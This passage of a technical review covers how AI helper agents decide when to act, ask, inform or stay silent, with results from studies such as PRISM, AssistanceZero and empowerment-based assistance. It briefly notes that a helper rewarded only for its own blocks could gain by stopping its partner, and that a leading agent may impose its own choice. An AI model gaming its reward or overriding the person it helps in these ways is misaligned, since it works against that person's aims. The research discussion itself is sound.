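If the model's first estimate of p_accept is within 0.1 of the threshold, the case gets a slower second pass with more reasoning. Fu and colleagues trained the model, Qwen3-8B, on probabilities from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They kept 1,800 examples, favouring those where DeepSeek-R1's probabilities agreed with the known labels.

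The test set, from ProactiveBench, has 233 clips of people coding, writing and going about daily life. Three language models voted on whether help was needed and welcome, and they agreed with a panel of seven volunteers on 89.1 percent of 229 sampled events. In the table, false alarms are the share of offers that were unwarranted, and F1 combines the share of offers that were warranted with the share of opportunities caught. All figures in the table are percentages.

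| Assistant | Opportunities caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Proactive, an earlier trained assistant | 100 | 50.2 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 73.8 | 26.7 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1 | 27.6 | 83.3 |
| PRISM | 98.9 | 22.9 | 86.6 |

PRISM raised fewer than half as many false alarms as the earlier assistant, but most of that reduction was already present in the untrained Qwen3-8B. Training mainly helped it catch nearly every opportunity without raising more false alarms. In a separate comparison, using the slow pass on only about 11 percent of cases raised F1 from 83.1 to 88.2. Oddly, this beat slow reasoning on every case, which scored 86.8. Fu and colleagues chose the margin of 0.1 because it scored best of the four they tried, so part of this lead may be luck.

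### When the probabilities are wrong

Even with the right threshold, a helper can make the wrong decision if the probability it compares with that threshold is inaccurate. If the kitchen helper takes β to be 0.5 when it is really 0.1, its belief after two steps is 0.881 instead of 0.599. It carries the plate expecting to save 1.57 steps, but on average it loses 1.8. If it takes β to be 0.1 when it is really 0.5, its belief after three steps is 0.646 instead of 0.953, so it stays out and misses an expected saving of 2.4 steps.

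A model is well calibrated if events it gives a probability of 0.8 happen about 80 percent of the time. Fu and colleagues tried three thresholds on the untrained Qwen3-8B, whose probabilities nobody had calibrated:

| Threshold | Opportunities caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 92.4 | 28.2 | 80.7 |
| From costs only | 38.5 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| From costs and p_need | 72.4 | 31.7 | 70.3 |

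The simple fixed threshold performed much better. Fu and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration, and their later tests are consistent with that explanation. In the trained model, rescaling the probabilities reduced the average calibration error from 21.5 to 12.2 percent for need and from 13.2 to 7.4 percent for acceptance, but raised F1 only from 84.9 to 85.7. Small distortions of the probabilities had little effect. However, a strong shift towards optimism raised false alarms to 46.8 percent, and a strong shift towards pessimism left the assistant catching only 37.5 percent of opportunities.

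There is a second possible explanation. When an appendix restates the rule in terms of odds, it turns a fraction upside down, and the default code described there has the same inversion. With C_FA = 1 and C_FN = 2, the two versions give these thresholds:

| p_need | Derived rule | Inverted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The derivation is sound, but the inverted rule makes the assistant more reluctant to step in as the user's need grows. According to the appendix, all reported results come from the inverted version. Yet when Fu and colleagues penalized false alarms relatively more heavily, the assistant made fewer of them and missed more opportunities, which fits the derived rule but not the inverted one. So it is unclear which rule produced which result, and the third threshold's weak results could come from the inversion as easily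 as from calibration.

Both versions also treat the harm from missed help and from interruptions as constant. Fu and colleagues point out that missed help does more harm near a deadline, and that an interruption does less harm once the user is visibly stuck.

### A price on every intervention

A designer may know how often a helper can step in without knowing how large a penalty to put on each interruption. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) convert such a limit into a penalty. A small language model does household tasks in a text-based simulation, and a better-trained model can take over for a step. A separate policy decides at each step whether to call this helper. Success earns 1 point, failure earns 0, and each call subtracts r points.

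A call is worthwhile if

extra chance of success > r · extra calls

The number of extra calls includes any increase or decrease in later calls that results from this one. If calling the helper raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7 and leads to no further calls, it is worthwhile when the penalty per call is below 0.2. If it leads to two further calls on average, the penalty must be below 0.067.

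To find the right price, Min and colleagues first record many attempts at the training tasks with calls made at random, which shows how situations develop with and without the helper. A second model estimates the chance of success from each situation. For any given r, dynamic programming then computes the best policy and the number of calls it should need, in minutes and without running the simulation again. They adjust r until this number fits the budget, and finally train a language model to imitate the resulting decisions. On the harder of two sets of tasks, where people give ambiguous hints and objects may move, the results were:

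| When the helper steps in | Success (%) | Calls per task | Predicted calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0 | 0 | – |
| Always | 67.5 | 7.8 | – |
| At random | 47.5 | 1.1 | – |
| When the task looks hard | 42.5 | 1.0 | – |
| High price | 47.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Medium price | 62.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Low price | 60.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

At the medium price, one call per task achieved a 62.5 percent success rate, compared with 67.5 percent for constant help. With only 40 test tasks, that is a difference of two tasks. One call per task also solved eight more tasks than a rule that calls for help when the task looks hard. That rule fails because it doesn't account for what happens after the helper improves the situation. The estimated difficulty drops below the threshold, and the weaker model takes over and gets stuck again. The predictions were less reliable at the low price, where the policy made twice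 as many calls as planned, so a strict budget would need some margin.

Rewards can also correct a model that is too quiet. *When2Speak* (2026) trains language models to join group conversations at the right moment. After supervised training on examples, a model missed 52.1 percent of the moments when it should have spoken. Reinforcement learning with separate rewards for accuracy, timing and avoiding needless interruptions reduced this to between 18.6 and 21.8 percent, but slightly lowered the overall score (macro F1 fell by 0.036). The assistants in the ProactiveBench comparison mostly offered help too often. In *PASK*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that many models are good at helping or good at staying silent, but not both.

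### Telling

A helper can also give the recipient information and leave the action to them. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, built a helper that decides at each step whether to share a fact, request one or say nothing. Neither agent sees the whole environment, so each may know where to find something the other needs. The value of sharing a fact is

R(share) = KL(recipient's plan with the fact ‖ recipient's plan without it) − C

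KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and C is the penalty for speaking. The value of a request has the same form, with the helper's own plan in place of the recipient's, and the value of silence is 0.

Suppose the recipient is equally likely to look for plates in either of two cupboards. Once it knows the right one, it always goes there, and the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. This exceeds C = 0.5, so the helper speaks. If the recipient was already 90 percent likely to open the right cupboard, the divergence is only 0.11 and the helper keeps quiet. The divergence measures how much a fact changes the plan, which is only a proxy for how much effort the fact saves. In the first case, it is 0.69 whether the wrong cupboard is one step away or at the other end of the house.

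In a version of Overcooked with two separate rooms, where finished food goes cold, the method gave a speedup of 44.6 percent. Its total cost, which also counts messages and cold food, was 58.1, compared with 65.1 for a silent helper. A helper that reported every finished subtask and regularly asked for updates did worse than the silent one, with a cost of 72.0. In simulated homes, the method's speedup was 55.8 percent across 25 scenarios. A helper that shared random facts about objects did slightly better there than a silent one because it occasionally mentioned something useful.

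That small advantage disappeared when 12 people replaced the simulated recipient. They stopped paying attention to the helper after too many irrelevant remarks. A constant C doesn't capture this effect, because a useless message also lowers the value of later ones. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) partly addresses this with a penalty for interrupting that depends on how long ago the robot last asked a question.

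### Asking

Tang and colleagues combine all these options into one decision with four modes: silent, ask, assist and act. "Assist" means offering something the recipient can refuse, such as a suggestion or a draft, while "act" changes the world directly. Suppose the kitchen helper can hold out a plate instead of carrying it to the table. The offer saves 2 steps if the recipient wants it and loses 1 if not, and the effort is 1 either way. At belief p, the offer is worth 3p − 2 and carrying the plate is worth 12p − 9. The helper should therefore stay silent when p is below 0.67, offer the plate between 0.67 and 0.78, and carry it above 0.78. At 0.731, where carrying the plate would be a mistake, an offer is worth 0.19.

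The helper can also ask "table or dishwasher?", as in the earlier example. If the savings and losses are the same for both jobs, a true answer lets it gain B − c = 3. Acting on a wrong guess gives −L − c = −9, which is 12 less. Asking is therefore better than acting at once if the question costs less than

(1 − p) · (B + L)

This quantity is the expected regret of acting now, which *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses to model when people ask a clarifying question. At a belief of 0.881, the expected regret is 1.43 steps, so a question that takes 1 step is worth asking. At 0.953, it is 0.57 steps, so the helper should carry the plate without asking.

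The loss L depends on whether the recipient can correct a mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* includes this in the choice between asking and acting, whereas earlier work on clarification usually assumed that the conversation ends once the assistant acts. If the recipient can stop the helper early, so that wrong help wastes only 2 steps, the regret at 0.881 falls to 0.72 and asking is no longer worthwhile.

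A question can greatly reduce the helper's uncertainty without changing what the helper does. For example, if the recipient wants the same plate on the table for lunch or for dinner, the helper doesn't need to know which meal it is. *Open-Ended Goal Inference* picks the question that most reduces uncertainty about the goal, so it risks asking questions like this. Tang and colleagues instead value an answer by its effect on later decisions. They also treat permission as a strict limit. The helper may ask for permission, but it may not take an action the recipient hasn't allowed, however large the expected saving.

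### People who pass their turn

People also hold back when they are unsure. In *Help me help you*, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 80 pairs of people play ten games each. Ten coloured blocks lay in three rooms, and one player, the recipient, had a secret goal, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C, from a set of 48. The players took turns, with the recipient moving one block at a time and the helper either moving a block or passing.

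Helpers passed more than 40 percent of the time on their first turn but only about a quarter of the time overall, and they made more useful moves as the game went on. Recipients' useful first moves ruled out more goals than useful moves picked at random, which made waiting more worthwhile. In one layout, moving a blue block into room C and lifting a green block off a blue one both bring the recipient one move closer to the goal, but the first move fits six of the possible goals and the second fits twelve.

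Kumar and Steyvers compared two models of the helper. The first uses the averaging rule and gives passing a value of 0. It moved a block on the first turn far more often than people did. The second, the "careful helper", is more likely to pass when the two most probable goals are close in probability, and it matched people more closely. This match is weaker evidence for the careful helper than it seems, because that model has an extra parameter just for passing, and Kumar and Steyvers fitted both models only to first moves.

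The gap in probability between the top two goals also doesn't measure how harmful a mistake would be. "Blue blocks to room C" and "blue blocks to the left half of room C" may be equally likely, but moving a blue block into the left half serves both. A helper that reasons about consequences would make that move at once, whereas the careful helper would tend to pass. The experiment doesn't show which approach people take. Some may have been waiting for evidence, in line with the value-of-waiting calculation, while others, as Kumar and Steyvers acknowledge, may not have known which goals were possible.

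## Training a helper by reinforcement learning

The decision rules and planners described so far require a designer to list the possible goals or work out the benefits of helping and the harm from mistakes. A helper can instead learn its whole policy by reinforcement learning. This takes millions of steps, far more than any person would sit through, so the helper usually trains with a simulated recipient.

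### A helper that learned not to build

Laidlaw and colleagues use a Minecraft game in which only the recipient can see the plan of a house. The recipient and the helper build in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. At each step, each can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives over 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. A correct placement or removal earns the pair 1 point, and a wrong one loses them 1.

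Laidlaw and colleagues first trained a helper with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO runs the current policy for a while and calculates an advantage A for each action, which is how much better things went afterwards than the network had expected. It then changes the policy to increase

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps ρ within the given limits. If ε = 0.2 and an action with an old probability of 0.10 went well, raising its probability above 0.12 does not increase the objective any further, so one lucky episode cannot change the policy much.

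PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the plans. When the plan was hidden, the helper it trained built 0.0 percent of the house, and the simulated recipient needed 203 placements and removals, compared with 200 alone.

One reason is that early guesses are mostly wrong. When a correct block gains as much as a wrong one loses, and effort carries no penalty, the intervention threshold is 0.5. An untrained helper is right far less often than that, so early on it mostly learns that building loses points. It then stops building and has few successes to learn from.

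The shared reward makes learning harder still, because it includes the points the recipient earns. Suppose these points vary with a standard deviation of 5 over the steps after a helper's action, and a good placement adds 1. After 25 tries, the average has a standard error of 1, as large as the effect. Halving that error takes 100 tries in total. Even a sensible placement that is right 70 percent of the time loses a point in the other 30 percent.

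Laidlaw and colleagues tried several remedies. They removed the network's memory, rewarded the helper only for its own blocks, and added a training term that favoured the right type of block wherever a block belonged. With the best combination, the helper built 7.2 percent of the house. Rewarding only the helper's own blocks also changes its incentives, since it could then gain reward by stopping the recipient and doing the work itself. An appendix lists 21 combinations of settings, and the helper built more than 1 percent of the house in only two of them. In another, it scored −14.4 percent, meaning it did more damage than good.

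### Separating prediction from action

The method that worked, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. Tree search tries out sequences of actions in simulation before choosing one. To do this, it has to know the reward and the next state that each action leads to. In the building game, both depend on the hidden plan, because the recipient's next action depends on it too. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network to predict what the search needs. The network reads everything that has happened so far and has four outputs:

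- probabilities for the helper's own next action
- the return to expect from this point on
- the plan, as a probability for each of the ten block types at every position
- probabilities for the recipient's next action

Each simulation in the search starts from the present and picks the helper action a with the highest

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average return the search has found so far for action a, π(a) is the network's probability for a, N(a) is how often the search has tried a, N is the total number of tries, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c = 1 and the search has made 16 tries. An action tried 11 times, with Q = 0.6 and π = 0.3, scores 0.6 + 0.3 × 4/12 = 0.7. Another tried once, with Q = 0.5 and π = 0.2, scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.9, so the search tries it next.

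The search then draws a recipient action from the network's predictions and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted plan. If the network predicts a 0.8 probability that stone belongs at a position and a 0.2 probability that nothing does, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. Each simulation continues until it reaches a sequence of events that no earlier simulation reached, where the network estimates the remaining return. After 100 simulations, the helper favours the actions the search tried most.

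Within a single step, this resembles the averaging rule. However, the network updates its prediction of the plan after every imagined action by the recipient, so the search can also find that waiting to see what the recipient does is worthwhile.

To make training data, Laidlaw and colleagues ran 256 games in parallel, each with a house from a training set and a simulated recipient whose policy was fixed. After every 64 steps, they paused the games and updated the network. Each update moved the network's action probabilities towards the search's choices, its expected return towards the pair's actual return, and its predictions of the plan and the recipient's actions towards the true ones. The helper cannot see the plan during play, but the simulator stores it and can supply it for the updates. The helper can therefore learn from every step the recipient takes even before placing a block, which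 PPO's helper could not.

The table shows the results over 1,000 episodes in houses that were not in the training set. Each PPO variant includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Helper | House completed (%) | Recipient's actions | Built by helper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| PPO, with memory | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| PPO, without memory | 72.4 | 200 | 2.2 |
| Reward only for own blocks | 74.0 | 200 | 3.5 |
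| Extra term for block type | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |
| AssistanceZero, search only in training | 80.2 | 158 | 27.3 |

With AssistanceZero's help, the recipient took about a fifth fewer actions, and the pair finished more of the house. Turning the search off after training made no difference, so the search was mainly useful for producing good examples for the network to learn from. AssistanceZero trained for longer than PPO (about 8.2 million steps against 4.9 million), but more training would probably not have helped the PPO helper, which had almost stopped building.

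Predicting the plan is not enough by itself. When Laidlaw and colleagues added a plan-prediction task to the best PPO variant, the helper's share of the house fell from 7.2 to 2.8 percent. PPO does not use such predictions to plan ahead. Without memory, a helper trained with AssistanceZero contributed nothing. AssistanceZero also tended to overfit its predictions to the houses it had seen most recently. Adding a training term that keeps new predictions close to earlier ones raised the helper's share from 18.1 to 25.2 percent in a smaller test.

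### Eight simulated recipients

A helper that does well with one simulated recipient may still fail with a person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the recipient, using recordings of five people who built 18 houses in total. In half of the recordings, an experienced player helped without seeing the plan.

Two of the models, trained with PPO and AlphaZero, learned to build as well as possible. The PPO model includes some randomness and is roughly Boltzmann-rational. Three others learned to imitate the recordings of people working alone, working with help, or both. The last three used piKL, which runs a tree search for reward but starts from an imitation model's probabilities, so it looks for good actions among those a person might take.

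In the table, prediction error is cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the actions people took. The other columns show how much of the house each model completed alone.

| Recipient model | Error, people alone | Error, people with help | After 5 min (%) | After 10 min (%) | After 20 min (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
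| Imitation, alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13 | 30 | 58 |
| Imitation, with help | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18 | 40 | 71 |
| Imitation, both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17 | 41 | 71 |
| piKL, alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40 | 66 | 82 |
| piKL, with help | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42 | 74 | 92 |
| piKL, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44 | 75 | 91 |
| People | – | – | 42 | 80 | 95 |

An error of 1.89 means that the model gave people's actions a typical probability of about 15 percent, while an error of 6.85 means about 0.1 percent. The imitation models predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors led them into situations that the recordings did not cover. The piKL models predicted slightly worse but built at close to human speed, partly because the researchers considered that speed when choosing how closely piKL should follow the imitation model.

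They then trained a helper with each model and tested it with all eight. Helpers that had practised with piKL did best overall, and those that had practised with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. A helper that has practised with a near-perfect builder has little reason to expect mistakes, so it may treat a person's misplaced block as part of the plan. Practising with an imitation model carries a different risk, because the helper gets used to a slow partner that gets lost in situations where a person would not.

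### Sixteen players

For the final tests, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the helper trained with the piKL model based on all the recordings. They compared it with two helpers that learned by imitation. One predicted the recipient's next action and took it when confident, much like code autocomplete. The other started from the first one's network and learned to imitate the experienced human helper.

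The piKL recipient needed 245 actions alone, 240 and 241 with the two imitators, and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built 26 percent of the house. The second imitator had recordings of human help on only nine houses to learn from, so these results are weak evidence about what imitation could achieve with more data.

Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the second imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They did not know which helper they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer placements and removals with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided).

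Players were impressed by how the helper responded to corrections. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it often broke the other wrong ones itself. The helper had never played with a person before the study, so the result supports practising with piKL. However, the study measured actions rather than time or attention, and a player who has to keep correcting the helper may save actions but not much effort.

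### Recipients that never change

Each of these helpers trained with a recipient whose policy was frozen. Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021) used the same setting for a much simpler experiment in *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them*. They trained four types of agent, each of which walked to its own favourite among four goals in a seven-by-seven grid, often with an L-shaped wall in the way. The helper only had to decide whether to open a shortcut through the wall, which incurred a small penalty. Before deciding, it watched the first four steps of four earlier episodes with the same agent in other layouts.

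Practice with live recipients can take a lot of resources, but recordings of them acting alone may already exist. Keurulainen and colleagues therefore first trained part of the helper's network on such recordings to predict either the recipient's next action or its goal. They then trained the whole helper with PPO.

| Helper | Average return |
|---|---|
| Never opens the wall | −5.85 |
| Always opens the wall | −5.19 |
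| Sees only the current layout | −4.82 |
| Also watches the agent, no recordings | −4.66 |
| Recordings, predicting actions | −4.59 |
| Recordings, predicting goals | −4.59 |
| Is told the goal | −4.48 |

About half of the improvement over always opening the wall required no knowledge of the agent. If all four goals are on the far side of the wall, a shortcut is useful whichever one the agent wants. A helper that watched the agent, but had no prior training on recordings, closed about 47 percent of the remaining gap to a helper that was told the goal. Prior training raised this to 68 percent. Training the helper to predict actions worked as well as training it to predict goals, so the recordings did not need goal labels.

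Each test used new layouts but the same types of agent as in training. The agents also acted as if there were no helper. A helper trained this way could fail with a recipient that has an unfamiliar goal, or that changes course because it expects the wall to open.

### Agents that learn together

Agents can also practise together while all of them are still learning. In *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a separate task in a gridworld, such as reaching token 6 and then token 8. Some tokens were in rooms whose doors opened only while an agent stood on a button of the same colour. The researchers wrote each task as a finite automaton, a diagram of stages used to track how far the agent has got. Every agent could see all the tasks, so none had to infer a goal.

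The team earned 1 point only when all tasks were complete, which might take many correct steps in a row. To make learning easier, each agent also received a bonus for its own task:

R_i = R_team + γ · Φ_i(after) − Φ_i(before)

Φ_i is 0 until agent i finishes its task and 1 afterward. Yalcinkaya and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that a bonus of this form does not change the best team policy. None of the teams they trained without the bonus got beyond poor solutions. When they added the bonus and used a network already trained to represent tasks, two agents completed all their tasks in 82 percent of episodes in one layout, and four agents did so in 74 percent in a larger one. The two agents succeeded in 52 percent of episodes when the tasks had up to ten stages instead of the five used in training.

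In some episodes, the agents helped one another without being told to. In one, where both had to enter the same room, one agent stood in the doorway and kept the door open while the other came up behind it. In another, an agent without any task stood on a button so that its partner could reach one nearby token instead of two others, then kept out of the partner's way. The team reward is discounted, so even an agent with nothing left to do receives more reward if the team finishes early. These are selected examples, and Yalcinkaya and colleagues did not count how often such help occurred.

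All the agents in a team used the same trained policy, and the tests did not pair them with agents from other training runs. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can matter, using a version of Overcooked in which two cooks must settle on one of three salads without talking. Agents that had learned together succeeded in every episode with their training partners, but in only 18.75 percent of episodes with partners from other runs. Some pairs failed even though both agents had learned to make the same salad. Over thousands of games, training partners can develop habits that other agents don't understand, such as treating a step to the left as a signal.

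Learning together is less of a problem for a pair that will stay together than for a household robot that starts work with a stranger, with whom it has no shared history. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a pair that stays together, and their guarantee holds for any learning rule the helper uses, provided its average regret shrinks towards zero.

### Partners that adapt

Training a helper with fixed partners keeps the pair from developing private conventions, because the partners don't learn. But people adjust to the agent they work with. In the salad game, agents trained only with fixed partners succeeded about 95 percent of the time with other fixed partners, but only 35 to 63 percent of the time, depending on the network, with partners that adapted. These agents had learned to wait and follow, so the pair could get stuck when the other cook did the same.

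Biswas and colleagues therefore trained agents in layers. They hand-coded the bottom layer as cooks that always make a certain salad. They trained the next layer to adapt to these cooks, then froze it. The final agent practised with these frozen, adaptive agents. This raised the six tested networks' success rates with new adaptive partners to between 68 and 92 percent. The comparison favours the layered method because the same procedure produced both the practice partners and the test partners.

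A study with 25 people provides more independent evidence. People paired with the layered agent delivered a dish in 79.6 percent of episodes, compared with 52.0 percent for those paired with PACE, an existing method that trains an agent with fixed partners. The success rate also rose over successive episodes with the layered agent but stayed flat with PACE.

The final agent practised with partners that wait, and it learned to lead. It chose a salad before its partner did in 79.6 percent of episodes with simulated partners. Leading is useful when every salad earns the same reward, but a recipient may want a particular one, and the agent could impose its own choice before seeing what the recipient wants. Biswas and colleagues leave hidden goals to future work.

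### Practising with many partners in many places

Another approach is to vary the partners, the surroundings, or both. *CollabBench* (2026) trains a language model with simulated players of different personalities and behaviour patterns. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) learns a model that generates partner strategies and trains a helper to respond to each. During play, the helper infers which strategy fits its current partner. The method did well in tests with people, but the paper limits its claim to new partners whose strategies resemble those in training.

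Varying the surroundings can reduce the need for varied partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained an agent only with copies of itself, but in many different kitchens. The agent could then cooperate with new partners, including people, even in unfamiliar kitchens. Habits that only work in one layout are of little use when the layout keeps changing during training.

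Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found limits to training an agent with copies of itself in many layouts. They used a simple foraging game with two goals, in which two agents are rewarded only if they stand on the same goal. An agent trained this way coped with new goal positions but did much worse with new partners. When both the partner and the layout were new, it earned about half as much as an agent trained with their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play. That method first trains a population of agents across many layouts, then freezes them, including some half-trained versions, and trains a new agent with all of them. The new agent also learns to predict the next state, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do.

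In Overcooked's five standard kitchens, the method did better on average than agents trained specifically for them, although it had not trained in those kitchens. In 100 other kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen failed almost completely. In a test with 73 people in two of the standard kitchens, the method scored higher than each of five alternatives, and players found it more adaptable and less frustrating. All the players had the same goal of delivering soup, so the study tested how well agents adapted to a partner's way of working, not whether they could infer what the partner wanted.

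### New teammates without further training

Training a helper with varied partners does not guarantee that it will adapt to a new one. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested sequence models, which adapt by reading the history of play while their weights stay fixed. The training data came from PPO agents that had each learned to cook with one of 80 fixed teammates, which were also trained by reinforcement learning. Algorithm distillation (AD) learns to predict each PPO agent's next action during training, so that it might reproduce the agent's improvement. The decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) learns to predict what the fully trained agent would do.

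The test teammates followed hand-written rules and fell into four families, ranging from cooks that did little without help to cooks that hardly needed it. A correct dish earned 20 points and a wrong one lost 20. The table averages the returns from six familiar kitchens.

| Teammate | AD | DPT | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does little alone | −3.5 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
| Stays in its own area | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
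| Follows a fixed sequence of jobs | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Takes the most useful job | 27.4 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| All | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

The returns depended almost entirely on the teammate. A helper that acted at random did nearly as well as the trained models when paired with the most capable cooks. The trained models lowered the returns of the cooks that most needed help. In one kitchen, AD averaged −18.0 and DPT −23.4 with these cooks, equivalent to about one wrong dish per episode, while random actions scored 0. In two new kitchens, AD averaged 2.6, DPT 6.9 and random actions 8.0.

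The models' returns also stayed roughly flat over 100 episodes with the same teammate. Showing the models the teammate's actions, enlarging the networks and extending the history to 10,000 steps brought small or inconsistent gains. Returns were moderately better with new teammates that had been trained by reinforcement learning, like those in the practice set, but still barely rose during play. The teammates' unfamiliar behaviour therefore explains some of the low returns, but not the lack of adaptation.

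These models learned from recordings and never practised with a teammate. The recordings also kept only the first 100 steps of each 400-step episode, so the models had little data on how work in the kitchen develops over a full episode. Live practice with the same 80 teammates might work better. The network of Mon-Williams and colleagues had practised live, and it learned its partners' speeds within a round and could assign them jobs.

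## Helping without inferring a goal

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) introduces a helper that expands what the recipient can do instead of inferring a goal. In its example, a person faces four closed doors and wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer the goal wrongly picks B and opens that door. The paper's helper opens both B and C and lets the person choose. It leaves the other two closed because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

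Such a helper needs no list of goals and cannot settle on the wrong one, but it needs a way to measure how much the recipient can do.

### Counting options

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) proposes three measures of choice. A small gridworld shows how they differ. The recipient starts in cell 2 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a door between cells 2 and 3. It has two steps, and at each one it can go left, go right or stay. Walking into a wall or a closed door leaves it where it is.

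Discrete choice is the number of different states the recipient could be in after n steps:

DC_n(s) = |{ s′ : the recipient can be in s′ n steps after s }|

With the door closed, the recipient can end in cell 1 or 2, so discrete choice is 2. Opening the door lets it end in any of cells 1 to 4, which raises discrete choice to 4.

Entropic choice also takes into account how likely each of these states is under the recipient's policy:

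EC_n(s) = −Σ_s′ P(s′ | s) · log₂ P(s′ | s)

P(s′ | s) is the probability that the recipient is in s′ n steps after being in s. If it moves at random, nine pairs of moves are equally likely. With the door open, three of them end in cell 1, three in cell 2, two in cell 3 and one in cell 4, which gives an entropy of 1.89 bits. With the door closed, four end in cell 1 and five in cell 2, which gives 0.99 bits.

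Immediate choice is the entropy of the recipient's next action:

IC(s) = −Σ_a π(a | s) · log₂ π(a | s)

Immediate choice is the easiest measure to calculate because it doesn't require looking ahead, but the helper has to know the recipient's policy π. It also works only if different actions have different results, or if the policy changes when they don't. A recipient that moves at random pushes against a closed door as often as it walks through an open one, so its immediate choice is 1.58 bits whether the door is open or closed.

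Empowerment is an older measure, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the greatest influence that a sequence of n actions can have on the state that follows:

E_n(s) = max_p [ H(S_n | s) − H(S_n | a_1, …, a_n, s) ]

H is entropy, S_n is the state after n steps, and p assigns a probability to each sequence of actions. The first term measures how varied the final states are, and the second measures how uncertain they remain once the actions are known. The difference is the part of the variety that the recipient controls.

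| Measure | Door closed | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice | 2 states | 4 states |
| Entropic choice, random moves | 0.99 bits | 1.89 bits |
| Immediate choice, random moves | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 2 bits |

In the corridor, each action has only one possible result, so the second term of the empowerment formula is zero. Empowerment is then the highest entropic choice any policy could achieve. The two are equal when the recipient's own policy spreads its final states as evenly as possible. Random moves spread them slightly less evenly, so entropic choice is slightly lower than empowerment. The two can differ much more when the results of actions are random. If the floor were so slippery that the recipient slid to one of four cells with equal probability whatever it did, entropic choice would be 2 bits and empowerment would be 0.

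### Doors, dead ends and a game of tag

In 2021, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained helpers whose reward depended on how much choice the recipient had. To calculate this reward, the helper has to learn how the recipient tends to move from state to state, but it never sees the recipient's reward. In the simplest test, a door that only the helper could open stood between the recipient and its target, and the helper learned to open it.

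Results were less favourable in the dead-end test, where the recipient's target lay in a narrow corridor. A helper that looked only a few steps ahead blocked the way in. A recipient that can move in four directions or stay put can reach 25 cells within three steps from the middle of a large open room, but only 7 from the middle of a long corridor one cell wide. A short-sighted helper therefore blocks the corridor to stop the recipient from losing most of its options. The incentive to block disappears if the helper looks far enough ahead for the recipient to enter the corridor, come out again and still reach any cell in the room, but a designer who doesn't know the goal may not know how far that is.

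The third environment was a foraging game in which agents must work together to collect some items. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that, in this game, helpers trained to increase the recipient's choices did about as well as helpers trained on the recipient's own reward.

In a game of tag where helpers could shield the recipient from pursuers, the pursuers caught the recipient 2.87 times on average when the helpers had learned to increase its choice, and 6.94 times when the helpers had learned from its reward. Choice was probably easier to learn from, because it changes whenever a pursuer comes closer, whereas a catch is an occasional event that may have little to do with the helper's latest move. The result cannot mean that choice describes what the recipient wants better than its reward does. The reward penalises being caught, so a helper that had fully learned to maximise it would hardly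 have allowed more than twice as many catches. Tag also suits the method unusually well, because an agent that is running away wants little except room to move.

### Assistance via Empowerment

A year earlier, Du and colleagues had added the recipient's empowerment to the helper's reward:

R = R_general + c · E_recipient

R_general covers whatever the helper should do regardless of the recipient's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of empowerment. The helper has to observe the recipient's state and simulate where the recipient could go next, but it doesn't need to know the recipient's goal or policy.

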